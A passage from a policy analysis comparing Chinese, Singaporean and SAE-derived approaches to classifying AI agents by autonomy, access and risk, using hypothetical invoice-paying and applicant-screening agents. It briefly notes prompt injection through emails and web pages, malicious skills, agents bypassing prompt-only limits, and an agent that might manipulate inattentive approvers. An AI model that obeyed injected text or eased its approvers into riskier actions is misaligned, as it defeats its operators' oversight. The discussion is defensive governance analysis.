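Item 6 distinguishes the invoice agents well. C is the hardest to reconcile with it, because a firm that learns of a payment from its bank statement has no real final say. Item 11 distinguishes them much less, since paying suppliers is ordinary office work whether or not a person approves the payments. A regulator might argue that C belongs in finance because it moves money, but the Opinions mention finance mainly as a field for agents that control risk, for example by spotting card fraud.

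The payment convention fits the three versions almost exactly. A assists with payments, B pays by itself under a preset condition, and C pays by itself under very broad conditions. A bank that offered B or C as a service would have to report it first. But C uses the firm's own login, so the bank may believe that it is dealing with an employee. The "know your agent" checks would have to distinguish C from an employee before the convention could have much effect on it.

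The Opinions treat the screening agent very differently from the EU's Act. Item 11 doesn't mention recruitment, and the Opinions encourage agents for employment services. Item 6 protects the user, who in this case is the recruiter, so the applicant has no right to know about the ranking and no say in it. Any protection for the applicant would have to come from other law, such as China's rules on personal information.

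### The official reasons and the objections

In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official cites the State Council's target that use of new smart devices, agents and similar applications should exceed 70% by 2027. The official also warns that agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions create risks of privacy leaks, unauthorized actions and loss of control. Light treatment for everyday uses serves the target, while the classes of decision address the risk of unauthorized actions. The Opinions also set out a gradual move from easy applications to harder ones, which is a reasonable argument for not fixing every category in advance.

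That flexibility leaves it unclear who must do what. Wang Pengbo, an analyst quoted by Yicai, said in August that the payments industry had not yet agreed on how to divide responsibility or handle risks. Han Xia, a senior member of an industry ministry advisory committee, said in July that the institutions for governing the safety of connected agents needed further work (Zhu, 2026, *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉*).

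Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance, wants independent security audits to become a mandatory national standard for agent products, a proposal that bears directly on item 11. In Eastmoney's article, Xiang says the hardest problem is reliability in open environments, where an agent must handle all kinds of app screens and vague instructions. The argument concerned agents on phones, but it applies equally to C, which must handle the same variety of screens in an office. Self-assessment is a weak safeguard for such an agent because its provider cannot test every page it might open.

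Many Chinese experts are less worried about agents escaping control altogether. Geopolitechs summarises their view as being that the alarming scenarios assume unlimited resources and permissions, while in practice people can still impose spending ceilings, computing quotas and shutdowns. This argument holds for B if the payment system itself enforces the 500-euro limit. C's owner has set no ceiling and the Opinions do not require one, so the argument does not cover C.

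## Singapore's framework: factors for likelihood and impact

Unlike the EU's Act and China's Opinions, Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI covers task, access, autonomy and impact together. It lists ten factors for an organisation to consider before it deploys an agent. Some make harm more severe, and others make it more likely. The framework is voluntary and contains no tiers, so each organisation judges the overall risk itself.

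Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced the framework at Davos on 22 January 2026. In its announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) describes the audience as organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. IMDA, the regulator that wrote the framework, published version 1.5 on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. Much of the new material is case studies in which companies describe how they limit their own agents.

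### Range of actions and autonomy

IMDA describes what an agent can do along two axes. One is its action-space, the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow. This corresponds closely to access. The action-space is small for an agent confined to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running code, and much larger for one with a browser.

The other axis is autonomy, which depends on the agent's instructions and on how closely people are involved. An agent that must follow a standard procedure has less autonomy than one told to use its own judgement. For human involvement, IMDA gives four levels, adapted from five user roles proposed at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute:

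- The agent proposes, and a person reviews and approves every action.
- The agent and a person work together, and the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as making a payment.
- The agent operates and needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount.
- The agent operates and a person observes, perhaps auditing its actions afterwards.

Invoice agent A needs a person for every payment, so it belongs at the lowest level of autonomy. Agent B matches IMDA's example of a payment above a set amount, and a person at most observes agent C. The screening agent is harder to place because it ranks applicants without asking anyone, but a recruiter takes every action that follows.

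An agent's instructions and its level of human involvement can also imply different levels of autonomy. Suppose one agent follows a fixed ten-step procedure and pays bills without approval, while another chooses how to investigate each bill but needs approval to pay it. IMDA has no rule for deciding which is more autonomous.

### The ten factors

IMDA defines risk as a function of likelihood and impact, and lists five factors for each. The examples below are IMDA's, shortened.

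| Affects | Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Domain and use case | Summarising internal meetings | Carrying out financial transactions |
| Impact | Access to sensitive data | Public information only | Customers' personal data, especially if the agent stores it between sessions |
| Impact | Access to external systems | Sandboxed or internal tools | Sending data to other companies' APIs |
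| Impact | Scope of actions | Reading, or a few fixed tools | Writing, or using any page through a browser |
| Impact | Reversibility | Scheduling a meeting | Emailing people outside the organisation |
| Likelihood | Autonomy | Following a set procedure | Choosing every step |
| Likelihood | Task complexity | Extracting action points from a transcript | Applying a nuanced policy on sharing data |
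| Likelihood | Access to external systems | A knowledge base that trusted staff maintain | The open web |
| Likelihood | Outside provider | An agent built and run in-house | A vendor's agent that the organisation can't see into |
| Likelihood | System complexity | One agent working through a sequence | Several agents that decide together or hand work to each other |

Singapore's framework lists access to external systems as a factor in both impact and likelihood. It affects impact because the agent can send out data that leaks to the company behind an API, or disrupt that company's service with too many requests. It also affects the likelihood of harm, because the outside text an agent takes in may contain an indirect prompt injection. When Google and several Singapore agencies tested browser agents, an agent sometimes opened arbitrary web addresses when instructed to.

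The risk from outside input can outweigh the other factors. Stability Solutions, a data infrastructure company, runs 26 internal agents with very broad access to its information. It put tighter controls on its first public-facing agent, which only answers questions about the company and its products. That agent uses a restricted set of data, and employees check each outsider's message before the agent sees it.

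An agent can also have one kind of exposure without much of the other. For example, an agent that files tax returns through a government API sends out sensitive data but reads little that an attacker could have written. Listing external access twice therefore makes sense. It would distort the result only if a firm added up its risky factors, because external access would then count twice as much as reversibility for no stated reason.

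IMDA also recommends taint tracing, which means mapping how untrusted data can move through a system. For invoice agent C, the map would show a path from a supplier's email to the bank's payment page with no checks. The map is more informative than a "high" rating for external access because it shows where to put a check.

### How Dayos sorted its IT requests

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells software for automating office work, did what the framework leaves open and turned risk factors into tiers. It had replaced its own system for IT requests with an agent that reads each request, judges its urgency and complexity, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before the launch, Dayos scored every type of request on three questions:

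- How bad would it be if the agent got this wrong?
- Can the action be undone?
- Is it realistic for a person to review the work at each step?

The scores put each type of request in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | The agent proposes a solution, the user confirms or objects, and no engineer takes part |
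| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the list of accounts used in bookkeeping, failed API connections | The agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it |
| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Releasing software, changing security settings or permissions | The agent does not act |

For tier 1, a reviewer checks a sample of the agent's recorded reasoning "biweekly", which could mean twice a week or every two weeks. Dayos says it will reconsider some tier 3 actions once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have proved effective.

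Dayos assigns each type of request to a tier, so one agent works under three different rules. As with China's three classes of decision, the agent can be useful on routine work without gaining power over everything else. Dayos also lists which requests belong in each tier, which the Opinions do not.

Some of Dayos's choices are doubtful, though. Errors in tier 1 can cause lasting damage, although Dayos says they do not and considers every tier 1 action reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, changing it back does not erase what the impostor has read in the meantime. The user's confirmation does not help, because the user is the impostor. It is also unclear how a tier 1 access request differs from a tier 3 permission change, since granting access usually means changing a permission. The agent apparently classifies incoming requests itself, so it could put a dangerous one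 in the wrong tier before any engineer sees it.

Dayos also doesn't explain how the answer to the question about human review affected the score. If nobody can realistically review an action, that could be a reason to automate it or to forbid it.

All of this is the company's own account, and Dayos sells the platform the agent runs on. The company reports that the change took 45 days and saves 121,000 dollars a year in licence fees. It does not report how many requests the agent handled, how often it made mistakes or what the reviewers found. The 60% is a share of requests, so it is a poor measure of how much of the risk the agent now handles alone. The case is good evidence that a company can build tiers this way, but not that the tiers are safe.

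### Limits on whole agents at OCBC and MSD

OCBC, a large Singapore bank, set limits on a whole agent system instead of sorting its actions. At its private banking subsidiary, agents read clients' tax submissions, company reports and property documents, and draft a memo on where each client's wealth came from. They start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and each does a narrow job such as extracting figures or checking a draft. People review the work at critical points and approve the final memo. The agents make no decisions about credit or accepting clients.

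This is simpler than Dayos's method, and a request is less likely to end up in the wrong tier. But it loses most of the gains from letting an agent finish easy work alone. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a bank checking the source of a client's money.

The drug company MSD, whose case IMDA added in June, sorts agents into five levels of agency according to their permissions, data and human oversight. Agents at lower levels go through a light approval process, those at middle levels need an impact assessment, and those at higher levels need a review of the company's wider software architecture and, where appropriate, testing. Before MSD allows the highest levels, it plans to install software that enforces its policies while agents run. It also confines agents built into vendors' products to those products by default, because a vendor may not have tested its agent on other platforms.

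MSD's levels determine how much scrutiny an agent gets before launch, whereas Dayos's tiers determine what its agent may do on a given day. A firm could use both, in which case invoice agent B as a whole might pass an impact assessment but still need approval for each new supplier.

### OpenClaw and actions that need approval

IMDA has given more definite advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. It can read local files, remember earlier conversations and add abilities, called skills, that strangers have written. By default, it has all the privileges of the user account that installed it. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), published on 14 May, notes that a public database listed over 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw by late April, more than ten of them critical. Security researchers had found 824 malicious skills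 on OpenClaw's main marketplace by mid-February.

IMDA advises against using the open-source version for critical systems or sensitive data, and advises individual users not to use it for financial transactions. Elsewhere, it suggests "graduated autonomy", in which the agent handles low-risk work alone and a person approves high-stakes or irreversible actions. Its examples of actions that need approval are financial transactions, running code in live systems, deleting critical data and sending messages to outsiders on an organisation's behalf. It prefers several agents with narrow roles to one agent that can do everything.

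IMDA also acknowledges that an assistant needs broad access and some freedom to be helpful, and that both make it riskier. Users should accept that risk deliberately, not because they overlooked a default setting.

The surrounding software should enforce the approval requirement where possible, because an agent can bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. For example, a forged invoice might lead invoice agent B to exceed a 500-euro limit that exists only in its instructions. IMDA reports that Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, enforces the limits on its payroll agent outside the agent. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything outside the authorised limits.

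MLex's *Singapore uses OpenClaw case study to signal AI governance risks* (2026) interprets the advice as a sign of what regulators will expect. That is plausible, but for now a firm that ignores the advice does not break any rule of the framework.

### Classifying the four agents

The levels in this table are rough judgements, since IMDA provides none. They are based on the assumption that A and B follow a written procedure for matching bills to orders. The table leaves out system complexity and outside providers because the four agents, as described, do not differ on these factors.

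| Factor | Invoice agent A | Invoice agent B | Invoice agent C | Screening agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and use case | High: payments | High: payments | High: payments | High: hiring |
| Sensitive data | Medium: email and orders | Medium: email and orders | High: anything its logins open | High: applicants' personal data |
| External systems (impact) | Low: sends only drafts | Medium: a payment API | High: any website | Low: none |
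| Scope of actions | Low: writes drafts | Medium: pays through fixed calls | High: uses a browser | Low: reads only |
| Reversibility | Low risk: drafts are easy to delete | High risk: payments are hard to recover | High risk: payments and other actions | Low risk: changes no records |
| Autonomy | Low: set procedure | Low: set procedure | High: finds its own way through pages | Medium: weighs qualifications |
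| Task complexity | Medium | Medium | High: unfamiliar pages | High: varied careers |
| External systems (likelihood) | Medium: suppliers' emails | Medium: suppliers' emails | High: emails and the open web | Medium: applications from strangers |

C rates highest on every factor, and B is riskier than A because it can send money that the firm may not get back. Unlike the EU's high-risk list, the framework therefore distinguishes between the three invoice agents. C also uses the firm's logins, although IMDA advises that an agent should have its own identity, tied to a person or department responsible for it.

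A's low rating depends on the person who reviews its drafts and sends the payments. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's work and how long they take. If A's reviewer approves two hundred drafts in ten minutes, the firm effectively has an agent that makes payments without human review. A low rejection rate alone would be weaker evidence of careless review, since the drafts might be good.

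A firm can also use the factors to keep its assessment current. IMDA recommends a light review for small changes to an agent's instructions, and a full one for a new model or a change in autonomy. So raising B's limit from 500 to 5,000 euros should lead to a new assessment, even though the product and its purpose stay the same.

### Where two careful assessors could disagree

Assessors could place the screening agent in almost any tier. One might rate it by its worst factor and call it high-risk because it affects hiring. Another might consider the whole column and place it below B because it sends nothing out and changes no records. Both would be following the framework. A drawback of the worst-factor method is that it would also make A high-risk for handling payments, which would put all four agents in the same tier.

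IMDA's definition of reversibility supports the second assessor's view. It covers whether changes to data and systems are easy to undo, and the screening agent makes no such changes. A rejected applicant's lost job is hard to undo, but it counts only under domain and use case. However, IMDA's case study of X0PA, a recruitment software company, calls recruitment a high-impact domain. X0PA's agents score and rank candidates, while people stay in charge of shortlisting and final selection. An assessor who followed that example would rate the screening agent higher than a simple count would.

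Assessors could also differ over how to count human approval. On IMDA's two axes, autonomy includes how closely people are involved, but in the list of factors it covers only whether the agent follows a set procedure. Approval is considered later, as a control that reduces the remaining risk. An assessor who counted approval at both stages would understate A's risk.

B's small payments raise a more practical disagreement. IMDA lists payments, with no minimum amount, among the irreversible actions for which a firm could require approval, but one of its levels of human involvement lets an agent pay up to a set amount on its own. In a parliamentary answer on 6 May, MDDI (2026) was stricter, saying that organisations should not allow "high stakes or irreversible actions" without human review. Taken literally, that would require approval for a 20-euro payment and for every email to a supplier.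 Dayos's tiers would also be strict, because its top tier for automation requires full reversibility. A more lenient assessor would say that a firm can easily bear a 20-euro loss, so reversibility matters less when the amount is small. That seems right for a single payment, but errors can repeat, so B also needs a daily limit.

### Flexible guidance and self-grading

The government's main argument for guidance is that nobody knows enough yet to write good rules. Teo said in July that the errors and safety issues of agents are "honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*). The framework's short history supports this argument. Between January and May, IMDA added two of the ten factors, system complexity and outside providers. If a legislature had fixed the list in January, it would have had to amend the law to add them.

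MDDI (2026) also argued in July that existing laws cover many of the risks. For example, an employer that uses AI must still comply with the upcoming Workplace Fairness Act, which would give the screening agent's applicants some protection whatever tier the employer chose. Guidelines also let regulators learn what works before they make anything compulsory.

The objection is that IMDA lets each organisation decide for itself whether the risk left after its safeguards is tolerable. Dayos has good reason to judge its IT-request agent honestly, because its own staff will suffer if the agent breaks something. An employer has less reason to be strict about a screening agent, since the rejected applicants bear the harm. The same is true of the damage C might do on other people's websites. Self-assessment is therefore weakest for harms that fall on people outside the firm, and the framework has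 no separate factor for who bears them.

Members of Parliament have asked MDDI when the guidance might become binding. Sylvia Lim asked in May what would trigger enforceable standards for high-risk sectors, and MDDI did not name a trigger. Alex Yeo asked in July what thresholds would justify regulation, and MDDI answered that this depends on how firms deploy the technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work. When Cai Yinzhou asked in August about mandatory requirements, MDDI (2026) referred back to the July answer.

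On 7 October, a senior minister of state told Parliament that the government was reviewing how to strengthen its frameworks for agents' greater autonomy (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). A week later, IMDA released a kit for testing agents that covers which tools an agent used, what information it accessed and whether it kept to its permissions (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). IMDA also announced the first five companies accredited to test other firms' AI systems.

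Outside testing could expose a firm that has rated its agent's risk too low, but the testing is voluntary. The accreditation also certifies the tester's competence and finances, not the agent. A modest next step would be to require firms to record their ratings and reasons, as the EU does for providers that claim an exemption from the high-risk tier. Outsiders could then check the reasoning, and IMDA would not have to set weights or cut-offs while the technology is still changing.

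Financial firms may face firmer expectations sooner. On 7 October, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. They take effect a year later and let firms tailor their approach to their own risks (Xinhua, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*, 2026). MAS plans to consult the sector in 2027 on further guidance for agents (Tan, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, 2026).

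In November, the head of MAS, Chia Der Jiun, warned consumers not to give agents the login details of their financial accounts, because the safeguards are still too weak. Goh (2026) reports in *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* that MAS will develop a common "know your agent" protocol, an idea that China's payment convention also promotes. The protocol would cover an agent's authority as well as its identity, so a bank could use it to recognise invoice agent B and apply that agent's payment limit.

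## Levels of driving automation and the autonomy levels modelled on them

Singapore's levels of human involvement rank agents by how much they leave for a person to do. The best-known ranking of this kind covers cars and appears in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, first issued the voluntary standard in 2014 and wrote the 2021 edition jointly with ISO, the international standards body.

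An SAE level specifies who does which part of the driving. It does not measure danger, and it means little without a description of the roads and conditions the system is meant for. Proposals for AI agents mostly use the same division of roles, but for an agent that pays bills, a description of the conditions it is meant to work in may be more useful.

### The six levels

SAE International first defines the dynamic driving task as everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. This includes steering, accelerating, braking, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination or when to leave.

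The level depends on how the driver and the system share this task, and on who handles the "fallback", the response when something important breaks or the car leaves the conditions it was designed for. A person can drive on manually or stop. A system that handles its own fallback has to bring the car to a stable stop, for example on the hard shoulder.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
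|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: conditional automation | System | System | A user who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4: high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: full automation | System | System | System | Any road a typically skilled driver could manage |

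The user's role changes most between Levels 2 and 4. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. At Level 3, the user can stop watching the road but has to take over when the car signals, and the car keeps driving for at least several seconds after the signal. SAE International compares this readiness to noticing a fire alarm, which a person can do without watching the alarm. At Level 4, the user can sleep, because the car will stop safely if nobody responds.

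A level applies to the feature in use, not to the car. One car might offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 parking, and its driver could use all of them on one trip.

### Why a level is not a degree of danger

SAE International says that its level numbers are labels and do not imply that Level 4 is better than Level 2. It also says that nobody should call a feature unsafe just because it does not meet a particular level's definition.

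In its own examples, airport shuttles that run on a fixed, fenced course have operated at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, needs far more capable technology. If a regulator based duties on the level number alone, the shuttle would face stricter rules than the car.

SAE International therefore says that an accurate description of a feature needs both its level and its operational design domain, except at Levels 0 and 5, where the domain has no limits. The domain is the set of conditions under which the system is designed to work, such as types of road, weather, speed and time of day. For example, a truck may be designed to carry parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, along set roads and only in daytime.

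A level also describes what people are supposed to do, even if they don't do it. SAE International still classes a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep in the driver's seat as the person ready to take over. The manufacturer assigns the level based on how it intends the system to work, and SAE doubts that any set of tests could conclusively verify that level. The level also doesn't indicate how often the system fails. Engineers of industrial machines and cars set separate targets for failure rates.

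The standard avoids the word "autonomous", although the levels proposed for AI agents use it. SAE International found that some people used the word only for Level 5 and others for every level, and it points out that even the most advanced driving systems obey their users' commands.

### Five roles for an agent's user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. Their essay, from which IMDA adapted its levels, sorts agents into five levels by the user's role:

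1. **Operator.** The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request. It may suggest an action but doesn't carry it out until the user agrees.
2. **Collaborator.** Both plan and carry out parts of the task, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent leads the work and asks the user for advice and preferences. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over directly.
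4. **Approver.** The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for a consequential action.
5. **Observer.** The agent does everything alone. The user can read its activity log and switch it off, but nothing else.

The essay describes one research agent at all five levels, with the same model and tools at each. A user acting as a collaborator leaves the reading to the agent but forms the hypotheses. A user acting as an approver might only supply a key for an analysis tool and confirm the format of the report. Feng, McDonald and Zhang conclude that developers can choose how autonomous an agent should be, and need not make it more autonomous just because the model has become more capable.

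They also treat autonomy and access to tools as separate, so a user role, like an SAE level, describes only part of an agent's risk.

The essay warns against treating the levels as degrees of danger. An agent that earns money entirely on its own is about as risky as one that needs only a single click of approval to do so, but a company might rate the first as riskier under its safety rules.

### Placing the four agents

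| Agent | User's role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent A | Approver | It reads, matches and drafts alone, and a person sends each payment |
| Invoice agent B | Approver | It asks only about payments above 500 euros |
| Invoice agent C | Observer | It never asks for approval |
| Screening agent | Observer of the ranking, but in charge of the hiring | It ranks unasked, and a recruiter decides what to do with the ranking |

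In the original, A and B share a level, although B can send money and A cannot. A is not at the lowest level there because that level requires the user to plan the work as well as approve every action, and A's user doesn't plan the work. IMDA's version separates A from B because its lowest level is for agents that need approval for every action, which includes A.

The placements depend on where the task ends. If A's task is to pay suppliers, the person who sends the payments is an approver. If its task is only to prepare drafts, A finishes it without help and the person is an observer. The screening agent has the same problem, since ranking applicants is its whole task but only a small part of the recruiter's. SAE International avoids this by defining one task for every vehicle. A regulator that wanted to base tiers on user roles would have to define the task for each kind of agent. For example,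 it could define paying a bill as everything from the bill's arrival to the money leaving the account.

B also pays a bill of 499 euros without approval but needs a person to approve one of 501. Under SAE's approach, these would be two features with separate levels and domains, like a car's parking and motorway features. That description is more informative than one label for B as a whole, and it shows that the user is effectively an observer for most bills if most are small.

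### Certificates for a maximum level

Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The body could be a government institute, a non-profit or a company. A developer would submit a working copy of the agent with an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The certifier would run its own tests and issue the certificate or ask for changes.

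A certificate would cover a particular model, its instructions and tools, and the environment in which the agent operates. If any of these changed and that altered how the agent interacts with its user, the developer would have to renew the certificate, though the certifier could handle small changes faster. For example, giving B a tool for editing supplier records would require a new review. Renewal would help prevent tiers from going out of date after a sale.

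The proposal fits less well when the customer changes how the agent is set up. The developer holds the certificate, but the firm using the agent decides which logins it gets and when it has to ask for approval. An agent certified at level 4 would need software that stops an administrator from turning off every approval. Otherwise, the certificate would describe only the copy the certifier tested.

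SAE's doubts about testing apply to AI agents too, though perhaps less strongly. No finite number of test drives can show that a car will always manage its own fallback. But a certifier can inspect the payment software and confirm that it rejects any transfer above 500 euros without a person's approval. This inspection would be much better evidence than a hundred trials in which the agent asked for approval.

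The essay's method for measuring autonomy is less convincing, because it partly measures competence, which the essay distinguishes from autonomy. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is too low, a user gives it approvals, then advice and then closer help, until it reaches the required rate. The amount of help it needed determines its level. If C paid half its bills wrongly, it would need a lot of help to pass and could receive a low level, even though its owner lets it pay every bill unsupervised.

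### Levels that also count access

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes another five levels, with an explicit comparison to self-driving cars. Interface, a European policy institute, worked with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The levels depend on the range of tasks an agent handles, who decides when and how it acts, and whether it works in a closed system, on a few websites or on the open web.

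Including access makes these levels a closer measure of risk than user roles, but it also makes some agents hard to place. B has a narrow task and a few fixed tools, which suggest level 1 or 2, but it decides for itself to make small payments, which suggests a higher level. C rates highest however an assessor combines control and access. Interface acknowledges that making its levels measurable is an open problem.

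### How far the comparison with cars holds

SAE's driving task leaves out the choice of destination, so even a Level 5 car goes where a person sends it. Agents, however, choose many of their own intermediate goals. If someone tells C to sort out a dispute over a bill, C might search old emails, log in to the supplier's website or write to the supplier's bank. The owner chose none of these actions, and each could do a different kind of harm. Interface asks what an agent's equivalent of steering, accelerating and braking would be. There may not be one, because the set of controls changes with every website and tool.

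Users can also change an agent's autonomy settings more freely than drivers can change a car's level of automation. A driver can switch from a Level 2 feature to a Level 4 one during a trip, but the manufacturer designed both and set the conditions for each. An agent's user may turn off approval between two actions, for a task that the developer never tested without approval.

Handing control to a person, which is the weak point of Level 3 driving automation, is much easier for many office tasks. A car that hands over control at motorway speed may leave the driver only seconds to respond, whereas a software agent can hold a payment until the accountant returns from lunch. The number of requests for human help is a harder problem, since an accountant may get two hundred in the hour that a driver gets one.

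A parked car is usually safe, but an agent that stops partway through a task may not be. If B stops after making a payment but before recording it, it may pay the same bill again when it restarts. SAE International allows a Level 4 or 5 system to delay switching off when a user requests it, for instance until the car has reached a stable stop. An agent similarly needs time to stop safely. B would need to record any payment already sent, start no new ones and tell the accountant which bills are unfinished.

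### Whether people keep supervising

In the standard, SAE International considers driver-monitoring systems mainly useful at Levels 2 and 3, where it expects drivers to rely too heavily on a system that does most of the driving but still needs a person. It reports no significant misuse of Level 1 features in the field, and from Level 4 upwards the car does not need a person to take over. SAE gives no figures, so this assessment is an expert judgement.

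A's reviewer is much like a Level 2 driver. The agent does nearly all the work and its drafts are usually right, so the reviewer's attention matters only for the occasional bad draft. Feng, McDonald and Zhang list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of the approver level. They add that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's might exploit inattention by gradually persuading the user to approve riskier actions.

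Anthropic's study of Claude Code is more encouraging, since the experienced users who relied more on automatic approval also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have replaced approving each step with general supervision, which is closer to driving a Level 2 car than to sleeping in a Level 4 one.

The figures do not show whether people interrupted at the right moments. Experienced users may have given the agent harder tasks, which would need more correction. Programmers can usually undo a mistake they notice late, so supervision after the event may be enough for them, but it would not be enough for B or C, whose payments may be impossible to recover.

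This style of supervision has no clear place among the five user roles. Someone who turns off approvals but watches the screen is no longer an approver (level 4). An observer (level 5) can only switch the agent off, and the ability to take over at any time belongs to the collaborator (level 2). Turning off approvals could therefore move a user from level 4 to either level 5 or level 2, depending on what controls the product offers and how the certifier interprets them.

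### An operational design domain for invoice agent B

An operational design domain avoids some of these problems because it describes conditions that software can check even when no one is paying attention. SAE International treats the domain as one set of conditions, all of which must hold for a feature to work as designed. Level 3 and 4 features are supposed to monitor these limits themselves and refuse to operate outside them.

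The table sets out a possible domain for the payments that B makes on its own. Only the 500-euro limit comes from the original example. The other conditions illustrate what a cautious firm might choose.

| Condition | B may pay alone if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The firm has paid this supplier before, and its bank details have not changed in the past 30 days | B holds the payment, and the accountant phones the supplier |
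| Amount | The bill is for 500 euros or less, and B has paid no more than 2,000 euros that day, including this bill | B asks for approval |
| Order | The bill matches one open order in price and quantity | B holds the payment and reports the difference |
| Destination | The payment is in euros to a bank in the EU | B asks for approval |
| Tools | B is using only its calls for reading email, looking up orders and paying | The software blocks the call |
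| Supervision | The accountant is at work and can answer | B prepares the payment but waits |
| Systems | The order database and payment API are working normally | B makes a safe stop |

Most of these checks can run in the payment software, outside the model, where a persuasive email cannot change them. The daily ceiling also limits repeated errors. If B misread a batch of bills for 499 euros each, it could pay four of them before it had to ask.

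The domain would also make changes easier to notice. If the firm raised the daily ceiling or let B pay new suppliers, someone would have to edit a specific line, and that edit could trigger a new assessment. A written domain would also suit the certificates proposed by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, which have to specify the agent's environment anyway.

The idea is hard to apply to C. Its owner could list permitted websites, but each site has many pages, and the site's operator can change them at any time. A condition such as "ordinary web pages" would be too vague for software to enforce. To give C a useful domain, its owner would have to take away much of the freedom that distinguishes it from B.

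Even B's domain has a weakness that a car's usually lacks, because outsiders may try to fake its conditions, for example by forging a bill. The firm therefore has to rely on conditions that an outsider cannot easily fake, such as bank details already on file. "The email contains no hidden instructions" would be a useless condition, because the agent cannot reliably check it.

To assign a risk tier, a regulator would still need to consider what happens when an agent makes a mistake inside its domain, even if that domain is narrow. The screening agent could be limited to applications in English for a single vacancy and still rank people unfairly. SAE International notes that a manufacturer may limit a domain for business reasons, so a narrow domain does not necessarily indicate weak technology or a careful company.

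### Who is responsible at higher levels

Interface uses its levels to propose who should pay for the harm an agent causes, and models the proposal on two British laws. In its account, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in charge of a self-driving vehicle from criminal liability for the way the vehicle drives, and moves responsibility to the company behind the technology. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, an insurer pays the injured person quickly and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

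For agents, Interface would generally leave liability with the user at levels 1 to 3 and move it towards developers at levels 4 and 5, although its summary has the shift begin at level 3. Developers would include the companies that built the model and those that built the scaffolding. Interface would often hold them jointly responsible, so that an injured person need not work out which one caused the fault. It also suggests that strict liability, which applies even to a company that took reasonable care, might suit level 5.

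The argument for this is that liability should rest with whoever has control. A user who cannot see or stop what an agent is doing can't prevent the harm, while the agent's developer can add approval steps, logs and an off switch. Interface expects that developers facing more liability at level 5 would prefer to sell agents with clear points of control, such as approval for payments.

But an agent's user often decides how much control to keep. If less control always meant less liability, a firm could reduce its liability by turning off approvals, and C's owner would be better protected than B's. Interface recognises this danger and says that neither side should escape responsibility completely. Developers could also game the levels, for example by adding an approval button that they know customers will press without reading, to keep an agent at level 3.

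Interface also acknowledges another gap in the comparison with cars, which is that agents have no equivalent of official approval. Under the 2024 Act, the authorities have to authorise a self-driving vehicle before it goes on the road, which gives the person inside an official reason to trust it. When Interface published its proposal in April 2025, self-driving vehicles were not yet in use on British roads, so there was little evidence that the Act's division of liability worked even for cars.

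The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the British regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications, has taken a different approach to agents. Its March 2026 paper, *The future of agentic AI*, warns that organisations deploying agents they cannot explain may fail to comply with consumer, contract and data protection law. According to Digital Watch's summary of the paper, an organisation's responsibility for complying with the law stays the same however autonomous its agent is.

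The paper has its own five levels of autonomy, which the law firm Ashurst lists as tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor. These names describe the agent, whereas Feng, McDonald and Zhang name their levels after the user. "Operator" therefore means a fairly independent agent on the British scale and the user of the least independent kind of agent on the American one, so a contract that called for "operator-level" software could mean either.

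The four regulators followed the paper with a joint statement on 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, in which they explained how existing law applies to personal AI agents, without waiting for a new liability regime. On 16 November they wrote to ministers about what they expect of firms that bring such agents to market (*DRCF Joint Letter on Personal AI Agents*). When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK eight days later, the competition regulator repeated that the same consumer protection rules apply to these agents as to any other product (CMA, 2026).

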